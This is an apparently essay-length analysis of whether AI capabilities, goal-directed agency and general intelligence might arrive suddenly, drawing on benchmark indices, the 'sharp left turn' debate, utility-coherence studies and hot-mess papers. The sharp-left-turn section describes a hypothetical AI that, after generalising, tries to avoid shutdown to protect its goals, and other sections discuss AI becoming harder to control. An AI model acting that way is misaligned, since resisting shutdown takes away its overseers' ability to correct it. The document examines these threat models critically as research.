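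*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why a larger network helps less when text is scarce. Repeating the same text supplies no new rare skills. This applies the theory without really testing it. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites more direct support from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden in the average loss.

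Researchers have also seen networks learn individual skills abruptly during training. In "grokking", which Power and colleagues described in 2022, a network trained on a small set of arithmetic-like puzzles first memorises its examples and only much later learns the general rule. In the same year, Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads, small circuits that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. According to Michaud and colleagues, the study found that these circuits form in a discrete transition during training and appear in models of different sizes. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) proposes an explanation for sudden learning in networks trained on a formal language, an artificial language with exact rules. It likens the process to percolation, in which parts join up as they do in the network of towns.

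Grokking and the formal language concern artificial problems, so induction heads are the best evidence here that real language models have such transitions. But all of these changes happen within a training run. Comparing finished models shows only whether each one has the skill, and the addition experiments described earlier suggest that the chance of a model having it can rise gradually with size.

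### Single tests and the overall index

Recent benchmark results are a chance to compare sharp changes in single tests with a broad average.

| Measure | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% | 62.7% | 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 | 167 | 13 months |

ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests AI systems in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) gives the best score when the test was released, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's score. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports how scores on it rose between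 July 2025 and September 2026.

Both comparisons are imperfect. Epoch AI corrected the mathematics problems in June 2026, so the two scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The 62.7% score comes from the foundation's standard software and is fairer to compare with earlier models' scores. The change in software therefore added about 37 points.

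Astra's effect on the overall index was much smaller. Its score was only about six weeks ahead of the trend line Epoch AI had fitted just before its release, and well within the 90% prediction interval of 162 to 171. On another broad index, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra six points above its predecessor but level with Claude Fable 5.1, a competitor released the same week.

The averaging argument predicts these results, but they would be weak evidence for it if the method used to build the index produced a smooth line regardless of the data.

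### Does the index build in smoothness?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. The model's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D))), which is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI estimates C, D and s together from the models' actual scores, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

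Epoch AI's *Methodology* states that the estimates do not use release dates or computing power. The steady rise over time is therefore a finding about the models, not an assumption of the method.

The slope determines how suddenly models go from failure to success on a benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. At 14 index points a year, the expected score goes from 10% to 90% in nearly four years on WeirdML and in about eighteen months on ARC-AGI. If ARC-AGI-3 follows the same kind of curve, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra imply a slope of about 0.5, which would make the same rise take about eight months.

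The method smooths out some jumps. If scores jumped on one benchmark while the others rose as usual, the procedure would mostly assign that benchmark a steep slope and leave its estimates of the models' capabilities unchanged. The index is therefore poor at detecting a jump confined to one field. But if scores jumped together on many benchmarks of different difficulty, steep slopes could not account for it, and the index would jump too.

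The index also reduces each model to one number. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the method, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted, and that several did worse on a test of recognising places from images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the score into four kinds of ability. By its estimates, models have passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning and were reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic work in summer 2026, while human experts still led on fluid intelligence. The dates when AI matches people on different abilities therefore seem to be spread over years.

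Small jumps could be hard to distinguish from measurement error. The 90% intervals for the leading models of 2026 extend about three points either side of the estimate, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Scores can also shift when Epoch AI adds new results and recalculates them.

A straight line on the index can correspond to exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

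The index can at least reveal a lasting change of pace. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated benchmark results in which progress suddenly sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed, so an acceleration it detects needs further investigation to confirm.

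### Thresholds with a shared cause

The average score across many tasks can rise smoothly even if the tasks' thresholds are related, as long as the thresholds are spread out. A single number predicts most of a model's benchmark scores fairly well, which suggests that the benchmarks depend largely on one shared capability. Their average rises smoothly because they require different amounts of that capability and it grows steadily. The average would jump if the capability itself jumped, or if many tasks required nearly the same amount of it.

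Suppose 60 of the 100 tasks in the example require the same missing ability. The index would rise by only four points a year until AI systems gained that ability, and then by 60 points within two months. The main candidates for it are coherent goal-directed agency and fully general intelligence.

Training models to reason at length is a milder, real example, since it improved scores on many benchmarks. In September 2024, one of the first such models, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6 on the index. That was four points above Epoch AI's trend for models without this training, which rose six points a year, so the jump was worth about eight months of progress. Given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score, it could have been worth less than a month or as much as ten months. The lasting change in the rate of progress was clearer, as the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year.

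### A few advances that matter most

An average can also jump if a few tasks count for most of it. If one of the 100 tasks counted for half the index, its two-month flip would add 50 points. This problem fades over time in the quantization model, because the network learns the skills with the most weight first. But a skill's weight in that model is its frequency in text. A skill that is rare in text, such as devising a better way to train AI, might affect the world far more than a common one.

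Robin Hanson argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning most of its value usually comes from many small advances. He accepts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human examples and surpassed its predecessors, as evidence that AI progress is lumpy. Hanson replied that one big jump, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such sizes are distributed, though two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence.

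He also proposed a test based on citations. If each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, most fields follow the same curve. If progress were lumpier in machine learning than in other fields, a few machine learning papers should attract an unusually large share of the field's citations. Hanson expected no such difference. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his stronger claim that, by this measure, academic progress isn't lumpy in any field.

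Hanson noticed a weakness in the test. Citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its contribution. If so, every field would have the same curve, however lumpy its progress.

The gap between competing developers is more direct evidence. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about four months' progress of one another. If large single advances were common, one company should sometimes be well ahead, unless its competitors could copy it quickly. The small gap supports Hanson's view of recent progress, though it doesn't rule out a rare large advance.

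In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Eric Drexler had proposed that powerful AI could consist of many narrow services, often from different firms. Critics replied that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that systems trained as a whole tend to beat those assembled from parts. Hanson compares their argument with the old prediction that a few giant firms would take over every industry, and he expects very capable AI to need a lot of internal structure.

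So far the critics seem more accurate about products, since the same general-purpose model now writes code, solves mathematical problems and holds conversations. One improvement to such a model can raise its scores on many tasks at once, so a shared cause could have more effect than in an economy of separate services.

### Work that needs many skills together

A reader commenting on Hanson's post about citations gave the first nuclear bomb as an example of many small improvements producing a sudden jump. None of the improvements produced an explosion alone, so the maximum yield stayed at zero until people combined them all. It then rose to 22 kilotons.

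Averaging over many skills produces a smooth trend when each new skill adds something by itself, but AI can't do a job that needs several skills until it has all of them. Suppose AI gains 100 skills at even intervals over ten years, and each job needs ten of them, chosen at random. AI can do fewer than 10% of jobs for the first eight years, then reaches 90% in just under two more. The share of skills it has takes eight years to rise from 10% to 90%. The transition would be just as short with a million different jobs, because its length depends on how many skills each job needs.

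This may be the most important limit on the argument, because benchmarks often test abilities separately while real work combines them. But the jobs would need different numbers of skills, which would widen the transition again.

### When one success brings the next forward

The averaging argument also assumes that the dates of the thresholds are fixed, but they bunch together if each success makes the next one come sooner. Suppose the wait between flips starts at 1.2 months, as in the original example, and each wait is 3% shorter than the last. All 100 tasks then start to flip within 3.2 years instead of ten years, and the last ten tasks do so within about three weeks. AI that speeds up AI research could provide this feedback if the effect were strong enough.

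The index would show little early sign of it. In the first year the index would gain about twelve points instead of ten. That two-point difference is smaller than the ordinary variation of three points that would occur if the dates were random.

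## Whether goal-directed agency appears all at once

Goal-directed agency is one ability that could make AI systems' overall capability jump once they gain it. An agent in this sense works out how to bring about an outcome, changes its methods when they fail, and makes choices that fit one stable set of goals in very different situations. Some researchers expect AI systems to acquire this property quite suddenly, and to become far more capable and far harder to control when they do.

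### The sharp left turn

The best-known version of the claim is in Soares's 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects some team to eventually train an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and he doesn't mean that the AI improves itself. He models it on humans. Evolution never selected them for rocket engineering, yet with machines they far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity.

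Soares compares good thinking to an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system pushed far enough slides towards general competence. He argues that nothing similar pulls its goals towards the ones its makers wanted. In his example, a fictional team trains an AI to let operators remove it from games, and the training seems to work. After the "sharp left turn", the AI starts trying to avoid shutdown because it would interfere with whatever goals the AI has.

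He admits that he is summarising his view more than arguing for it, and one of his remarks suggests that agency could develop gradually. Humans, he writes, "aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense", and a mind needn't fall far into the well to do impressive things. If people reached the moon while only partly coherent, there may be many levels of partial coherence. Others reject his claim about goals. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities.

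Yudkowsky had argued along similar lines in conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021. He thought any search for plans powerful enough to solve very hard problems would be dangerous, whatever its designers wanted it for. Ngo thought AI might do a lot of useful science before it became strongly goal-directed. In a group discussion that year with Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked why general AI wouldn't just be ordinary AI scaled up fairly continuously.

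On their companion page at If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that humans may have crossed the threshold only once many different factors were each "good enough". They add that their case against building superintelligence doesn't depend on thresholds, which only make it more urgent to act early. Thane Ruthenis's argument that general intelligence is all or nothing is closely related, but it concerns ability more than goals.

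How wide the transition would be depends on the mechanism, and there are at least three possibilities.

### Parts that only work together

An agent can plan well and still fail because it forgets the plan or can't tell whether its last step worked. Suppose an agent finishes a project only if its planning, memory, checking and execution all work, and that they fail independently. If memory works 10% of the time and the other three each work 95% of the time, the agent finishes 9% of its projects. If memory also worked 95% of the time, the agent would finish 81%.

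The change would be abrupt if one invention fixed memory. If memory improved by ten percentage points a year, the share of projects the agent finishes would rise by only about nine points a year. Partial substitutes would make the change even more gradual, since an agent can keep notes in a file and a person can check its work.

If all four components improve together, the share of finished projects still rises gradually. Suppose each component follows the S-shaped curve that METR fits to long tasks, and takes 29 months to go from 10% to 90% reliability. The share of finished projects then takes about 22 months to go from 10% to 90%. With a hundred components it would still take about 20 months, because each component approaches full reliability slowly. If the four components instead improved in a straight line to 100%, it would take about 15 months. So needing several components at once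 mostly delays success, and a jump requires the last component to arrive suddenly.

### A system that settles its own conflicts

People sometimes notice that two of their aims conflict and decide which matters more. An AI that did this would waste less effort, and might become better at finding the next conflict. Let x be the share of its aims that fit together. Suppose it settles conflicts at a rate ax(1 − x), since a more coherent system is better at settling them but has fewer left. Suppose also that new tasks and experiences unsettle its aims at a rate bx. Then dx/dt = ax(1 − x) − bx.

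Coherence x decays to zero if a is no greater than b, and otherwise settles at 1 − b/a. The curve has a kink but no jump at the threshold a = b, as in the network of towns. a/b must rise ninefold for coherence to go from 10% to 90%.

The result changes if the system can settle a conflict only by using two aims that already agree, which makes the first term ax²(1 − x). Once a/b exceeds 4, there are two stable states, and which one the system reaches depends on where it starts.

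| a/b | Final coherence, first version | Final coherence, second version | Starting coherence needed in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | – |
| 5 | 80% | 72% | 28% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 11% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 5% |

In the second version, a system that training has brought to 25% coherence falls back to zero if a/b is 5 but climbs to 79% if a/b is 6. This is the closest match to the sudden onset of agency that proponents describe, and it requires a particular, strong kind of feedback. Nobody has measured a or b for any AI system.

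Soares's own example of human reflection counts somewhat against this mechanism. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but they don't try to stop enjoying good food for its own sake and eat only to have more descendants. People can evidently reflect a great deal and still have a mixture of drives. Most current language models also don't change their weights while in use, so a loop of this kind would have to work through their notes or further training.

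### One planner instead of many habits

Suppose a network could handle its training tasks either by learning a separate habit for each or by learning one general way of planning, and that planning takes as much of the network's capacity as 500 habits. If there are ten kinds of step, there are 100 possible two-step tasks, so learning habits takes less capacity than learning to plan. But there are 1,000 possible three-step tasks, so for those planning takes less. Lengthening the training tasks from two steps to three could therefore make the network switch from habits to planning.

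With this mechanism, unlike the others, a jump might show only on unfamiliar tasks. When the model switches from habits to planning, both solutions do the training tasks equally well, so scores on familiar tasks need not change. On unfamiliar tasks, only the planner would be useful. Soares predicts this sort of change when he describes systems that start to work well far outside their training. Grokking, in which a model switches late in training from memorising to a general rule, shows that such a change is possible in principle.

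The switch would be gradual if networks could mix the two solutions, for example by planning a few steps ahead and relying on habit for the rest. A planner that at first works only for software could also spread to other fields one at a time. Real training includes tasks of many lengths, which would make the overall switch more gradual even if it were sudden for each kind of task.

### What coherence theorems prove

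People sometimes use theorems from decision theory to argue that agency appears suddenly. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It ends up with A again and three cents less. Decision theorists call such a sequence of choices dominated, because the agent would have done better to refuse every trade.

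In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a more general result about preferences between gambles. If an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms, it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a single scale of how good each outcome is. Two of the axioms are transitivity, which forbids cycles like the one above, and completeness, which requires the agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Yudkowsky and others combine the theorem with the fact that dominated choices leave an agent worse off than it could have been, and argue that a sufficiently capable agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser.

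The conclusion doesn't quite follow. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an argument that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid these traps by refusing any action that, combined with its earlier ones, would guarantee a loss. The essay also gives the example of chess programs, which consider only legal moves and never try to hack the computer or unsettle the opponent. They are far better than any human player, although they have no preferences about most of the world.

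Shah made a different objection in 2018, that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility can depend on the entire history of the world. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a function that gives the highest value to exactly those twitches. Having a utility function is therefore not enough to make something goal-directed in the worrying sense, and a theorem that guarantees one is little help in predicting when a machine will start making long-range plans.

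The theorems also have no variable for capability, so they cannot be used to locate a threshold. The cost of incoherence is roughly proportional to the amount of it. If an agent is offered 1,000 sets of three swaps, and its preferences form an exploitable cycle in 1% of them, it loses 3 cents on each of those 10 sets, or 30 cents in total. If it halves the number of cycles, it loses 15 cents. This pressure would favour gradual gains in coherence, unless one of the feedback mechanisms came to dominate.

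### Are larger models more consistent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, several times and in both orders. For each model, they fitted a scale that gave every outcome an average utility and some random variation, then tested how well the scale predicted the model's choices.

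The fit improved steadily with model scale. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell to below 1% in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would give. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

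The cycle rate may fall sharply partly because of how it is defined. In the simplest case, where a model contradicts its own ranking with probability ε in every comparison, the cycle rate is ε(1 − ε). As ε falls from 50% to 30%, the rate falls only from 25% to 21%. After that, it falls almost in proportion to ε. So if a model's consistency improved steadily, its cycle rate would fall slowly at first and then faster.

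*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with choices that had consequences. Twenty models from ten providers chose between two questions or two pieces of office work, then had to start on the one they picked. For questions, cycles became rarer as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. But some models strongly favored either the first option or the second because of its position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for office work, and the office-work result could easily be chance.

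The two teams treat that habit differently. Mazeika and colleagues pool the answers from both orders, so a model that always picks "A" counts as indifferent. Wang and colleagues argue that preference cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. How much measured coherence grows with capability depends partly on this choice.

Other results suggest that a single utility function is too simple to describe even capable models. In an informal rerun of an experiment by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about six American ones. When the question made clear that saving one group meant letting the other die, the ratio fell to 1.7. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the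 person indifferent to swapping the items. They concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so this result bears only indirectly on whether models have goals of their own.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A model can rank outcomes consistently without having any of them as a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, which predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Three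 other models judged the pieces without knowing which kind of outcome had been promised.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a confidence interval that included 50%. The models seem to have been capable of better work, since what they produced when simply told to try hard won 76.8%. They did respond to consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their work was worse than with no sponsor and won only 40.5%.

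That last result shows that a model can act on what it reads about consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that the models' training had probably taught them to avoid, so the effect may be closer to a trained reflex than to the pursuit of a goal. The tasks were also short pieces of writing, which offered little scope for long-range planning. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against treating the rankings in *Utility Engineering* as a measure of motivation.

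### The hot-mess studies

The physicist and machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) instead proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", in which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He reasoned that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. To test the idea, he asked one group of people to rank animals, well-known humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

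The survey measured opinions, which may reflect how many chances an entity has to look inconsistent. A worm does few things, so it can't contradict itself much. A less coherent entity can also be more effective if it is capable enough. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Sohl-Dickstein's view that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the share of it that an entity applies coherently. By that formula, a system with ten times the capability and half the coherence would be five times as effective.

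He and others followed the survey with experiments on AI models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into bias, a consistent tendency to be wrong in one direction, and variance, the spread among a model's answers to the same question. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. One model always answers 110, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the first model scores 0% and the second 100%.

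The researchers ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The questions covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and AI safety. In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Because harder questions tend to take more reasoning, the researchers also compared replies to the same question. Replies with more reasoning than the median were much more incoherent than the rest, but about as accurate. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, however, incoherence fell slightly in all but one. Long reasoning may therefore be more a sign of incoherence than its cause.

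Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on every group of questions. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions but just as incoherent, or more so, on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. This experiment comes closest to testing whether training produces a planner. Larger networks got nearer to the target, and their prediction error fell along a smooth power law. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

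The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion depends a good deal on their definition of incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If a model's squared bias falls from 80 to 5 and its variance from 20 to 15, the model becomes more accurate and more consistent, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 75%. Incoherence can therefore grow while METR's time horizons lengthen. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, accuses the researchers of switching between their technical definition and the ordinary meaning of the word. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't determine the conclusion, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure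 combines failures with different causes and fixes.

Variance is also the easier part to remove. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging 30 independent answers would leave squared bias at 5 but cut variance to 0.5, so incoherence would drop from 75% to 9%. An incoherent system could become fairly coherent through better error correction alone, and would then pursue whatever its bias favoured. But Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't go back and try again.

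### Whether anyone has measured a jump

None of these studies found a jump, but most were poorly suited to detecting one. Wang and colleagues' correlation of −0.67 is about as consistent with a noisy step as with a noisy slope. If twenty models were evenly spaced in capability, and the lower ten had no coherence while the upper ten had perfect coherence, the correlation between capability and coherence would be 0.87. The models also came from different companies and were trained differently, so jumps at different points in each family would look like a gradual trend.

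There is one faint hint of a divide in the office-work test, where the weaker models had similar preferences to one another, as did the stronger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different training, or that some preferences emerge with capability. The stronger models also did more when they had free time and tools, while some of the weakest got confused and quit early. Here too the researchers report a trend, with a correlation of 0.65 between capability and the number of tool calls.

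The Qwen3 comparison is better designed because its models share an architecture and differ mainly in size. It gives fairly good evidence that consistency on exam questions has no sharp threshold below 32 billion parameters. But Soares was writing about systems able to master whole sciences, and he said in advance that he wouldn't count good behaviour in weaker systems as evidence against him. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he didn't specify the thresholds, which makes his prediction hard to test.

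The tests also measure different things from the agency in his argument. Choosing consistently between two sentences requires no planning, and a model answering an exam question has no chance to pursue an aim by other means. The reports that coding agents began to stay on task in late 2025 concern persistence at jobs set by someone else. A more direct test would give closely spaced versions of one model long jobs with obstacles in unfamiliar settings. Researchers could then change the wording, instructions and rewards, and measure how often each version still worked towards the same end.

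## Whether general intelligence is all or nothing

Generality is the other ability that could raise most of an AI system's skills at once. Some writers think a mind either can understand anything in principle or is limited to a fixed repertoire, with nothing in between. If they are right, AI might become general at a definite moment, even if its parts improved smoothly. The idea comes from computer science, where mathematicians can prove that an all-or-nothing property of this kind exists.

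### Where all or nothing is a theorem

A computing system is Turing-universal if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any computer can run, so a system cannot be partly universal in this sense.

Suppose a programming language can only store whole numbers, add one to them, and repeat a block of instructions a number of times fixed before the repetition starts. Repeating "add one" gives addition, and repeating addition gives multiplication. Every program eventually stops. But the language isn't universal. We can list all its programs that turn one number into another, and a mechanical procedure can take a number n, run the nth program on n, and add one to the result. For every n, this procedure disagrees with the nth program on the input n, so it can't be on the list.

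Adding one instruction, which repeats a block until some number reaches zero, makes the language universal. The argument above no longer works, because some programs now run forever and give no result to add one to.

This is a true threshold, and adding a single instruction crosses it, but few users would notice the difference. The original language could already do any calculation guaranteed to finish within 2^n steps for an input of size n, or even within 2^(2^n) steps. The only new calculations are those whose running time grows faster than any such formula, however many exponents are stacked.

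Universality doesn't imply speed either. A machine that holds two whole numbers, and can only add one, subtract one and check for zero, is universal. To keep track of three quantities a, b and c, it stores them as the single number 2^a × 3^b × 5^c. If all three quantities are ten, that number is about 590 trillion, and adding one to a means doubling that number, which takes over a quadrillion steps. Strictly, no physical computer is universal, because its memory is limited. A universal computer also can't learn unless it is given a program for learning.

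### Deutsch's universal explainers

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea beyond computers. He observed that when people improve a system for some narrow purpose, it sometimes becomes universal by accident, and called this a "jump to universality". For example, people can write any number with ten digits and a rule about position, whereas Roman numerals need new symbols for larger and larger numbers, and they can use an alphabet to spell words that nobody has coined yet.

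His most important case is people. He calls a person a "universal explainer", someone who can in principle understand anything that can be understood, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. Fourmilab's review of the book describes the emergence of the human brain as a "phase transition" in the history of the Earth.

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on Deutsch's ideas, derives this claim from the Church–Turing thesis, which says roughly that a universal computer can carry out any calculation any other machine can. If thinking is a kind of calculation, a person with enough time and paper could work through the thoughts of any alien or AI. But a laptop with enough memory could do the same, and nobody thinks a laptop explains anything by itself. The difference between people and laptops must therefore lie in the program, and no theorem shows that a program must be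 able to explain either everything or nothing.

Deutsch also uses "jump to universality" more loosely. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, he sees such a jump in Western society and credits it to that society's openness to criticism. This historical claim may be right, but it has no proof like the one about programming languages.

If Deutsch is right that "there can be only one type of person", there is only one jump. An AI past the threshold would differ from people only in speed, memory and what it had learned. Those differences could still be enormous. A mind that worked a thousand times faster than a person would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks.

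### Ruthenis and Shah

In 2023, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, made the most detailed case that general intelligence is binary. In his example, a language model is told that a made-up word, "vulpnftj", equals −1, and then uses the word correctly in a sum. In his view, the model can do this because training has already given it a slot for variables, which any name fits. He suggested that language models do everything this way, with slots for more and more abstract kinds of problem, but can't make new kinds of slot themselves.

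A general mind can notice, for example, that a mass of traders behaves like a single thing (a market), work out the rules markets follow, and use markets as a building block in its next idea. Ruthenis argues that until a system can do this, it needs outside corrections, from experiments or further training, to learn each new field. After that, it can build new ideas on its own earlier ones, so its progress sustains itself.

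He expected some delay before the effect showed, since people with modern brains hunted and gathered for many thousands of years before they built cities. But he worried that the delay would be very short for AI, because developers already train models with far more computing power than a minimal general mind would need. The new mechanism might form and come to dominate within a few steps of a single training run.

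Rohin Shah agreed that universality is binary but didn't expect a jump in capability. He thought the things that make a system universal, such as the complexity and generality of the rules of thumb it has learned, would improve fairly continuously. The system would become universal when they passed some threshold, but there need not be a dramatic change at that point. He found it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal. The programming language above fits his view, since it becomes universal without any visible gain in capability.

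Ruthenis replied that the jump comes from the self-sustaining process. Shah accepted that this would be a new feedback loop, but pointed out that others would already exist by then, such as AI that helps people do AI research. He saw no clear reason for the new loop to be much more powerful. He also noted that they were now discussing a jump in the growth rate of capability instead of its level, although a large enough jump in the rate would have much the same consequences.

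Ruthenis answered that existing data may be enough to determine new laws of physics or engineering methods. A mind that could find them by thought alone wouldn't have to wait for experiments. As evidence, he cited AI systems that predict protein folding better than any method people had designed.

That example supports only half of his answer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, the best known of these systems, learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and it is a narrow system by his definition. Its success suggests that data can contain regularities people have missed, but it isn't evidence that a long chain of untested ideas will be correct, because small error rates compound over such a chain as they do over the steps of a long task. How far a mind can get without experiments therefore depends on its error rate and on how well it can check its own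 work, and both could improve gradually.

The comparison with computers can also be used to argue against a future jump. The two-number machine shows that the threshold for Turing universality is extremely low, and there is no further threshold above it. One of Ruthenis's readers asked what he would expect to see if AI had crossed the threshold for generality long ago, perhaps with the simple neural networks of the 1990s. Ruthenis thought general intelligence also needed a lot of learned material to work on, because otherwise the hand-written AI programs of the last century should have succeeded. Learned material accumulates gradually, so this view makes generality less like Turing universality and brings Ruthenis closer to Shah.

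### Humans and other apes

Ruthenis's evidence for a threshold comes mostly from observations about humans. He says they can work out why any animal does what it does and have yet to find anything they can't model. If generality came in degrees, he would expect octopuses to regularly succeed through actions that no human could make sense of. This is suggestive, but people might just call something random if they couldn't understand it.

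The difference between humans and other apes is better evidence that capability can jump suddenly. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated five or six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet humans can build particle accelerators, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as stones for cracking nuts. If such a small biological change had such a large effect, a small change to an AI system might too.

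AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for what humans now excel at. It selected for short-term physical and social success, and it is quite unclear that humans outdid earlier hominids at that by an unusual margin. If apes had been selected for engineering, AI Impacts would expect animals with chimpanzee-sized brains to be humanlike but somewhat less capable. Christiano made the same objection in his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Developers try to make AI useful, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution didn't select for.

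How well this objection applies to language models depends on what their training rewards. Much of it rewards predicting text, and an ability to do science may be partly a by-product, as it was in human evolution. Later training rewards success at coding or mathematics directly. The objection therefore seems stronger for skills that developers measure and train than for skills they don't.

A related argument is that if tripling an ape's brain produced a human, adding hardware to an AI system might bring similarly large gains. AI Impacts points out that developers would then have used a great deal of hardware long before AI reached human level. The easy gains would come early, unless the opportunity to use more hardware suddenly opened up late in development.

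### A threshold in copying

The gap between humans and other apes may also have less to do with individual minds than it seems. No one person could invent a satellite from scratch. People can build satellites because each generation keeps most of what earlier ones learned and adds to it, which biologists call cumulative culture. Cumulative culture may itself have a threshold, starting only once people copy one another accurately enough.

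In a hypothetical example, each generation has ten young apes who may learn a skill from any adult who knows it, and the skill dies out if all ten fail. If each ape has a 30% chance of learning it, the skill lasts about 35 generations on average. At 40% it lasts about 165, and at 50% more than 1,000. A small improvement in copying therefore gives the group much more time to improve the skill or combine it with another.

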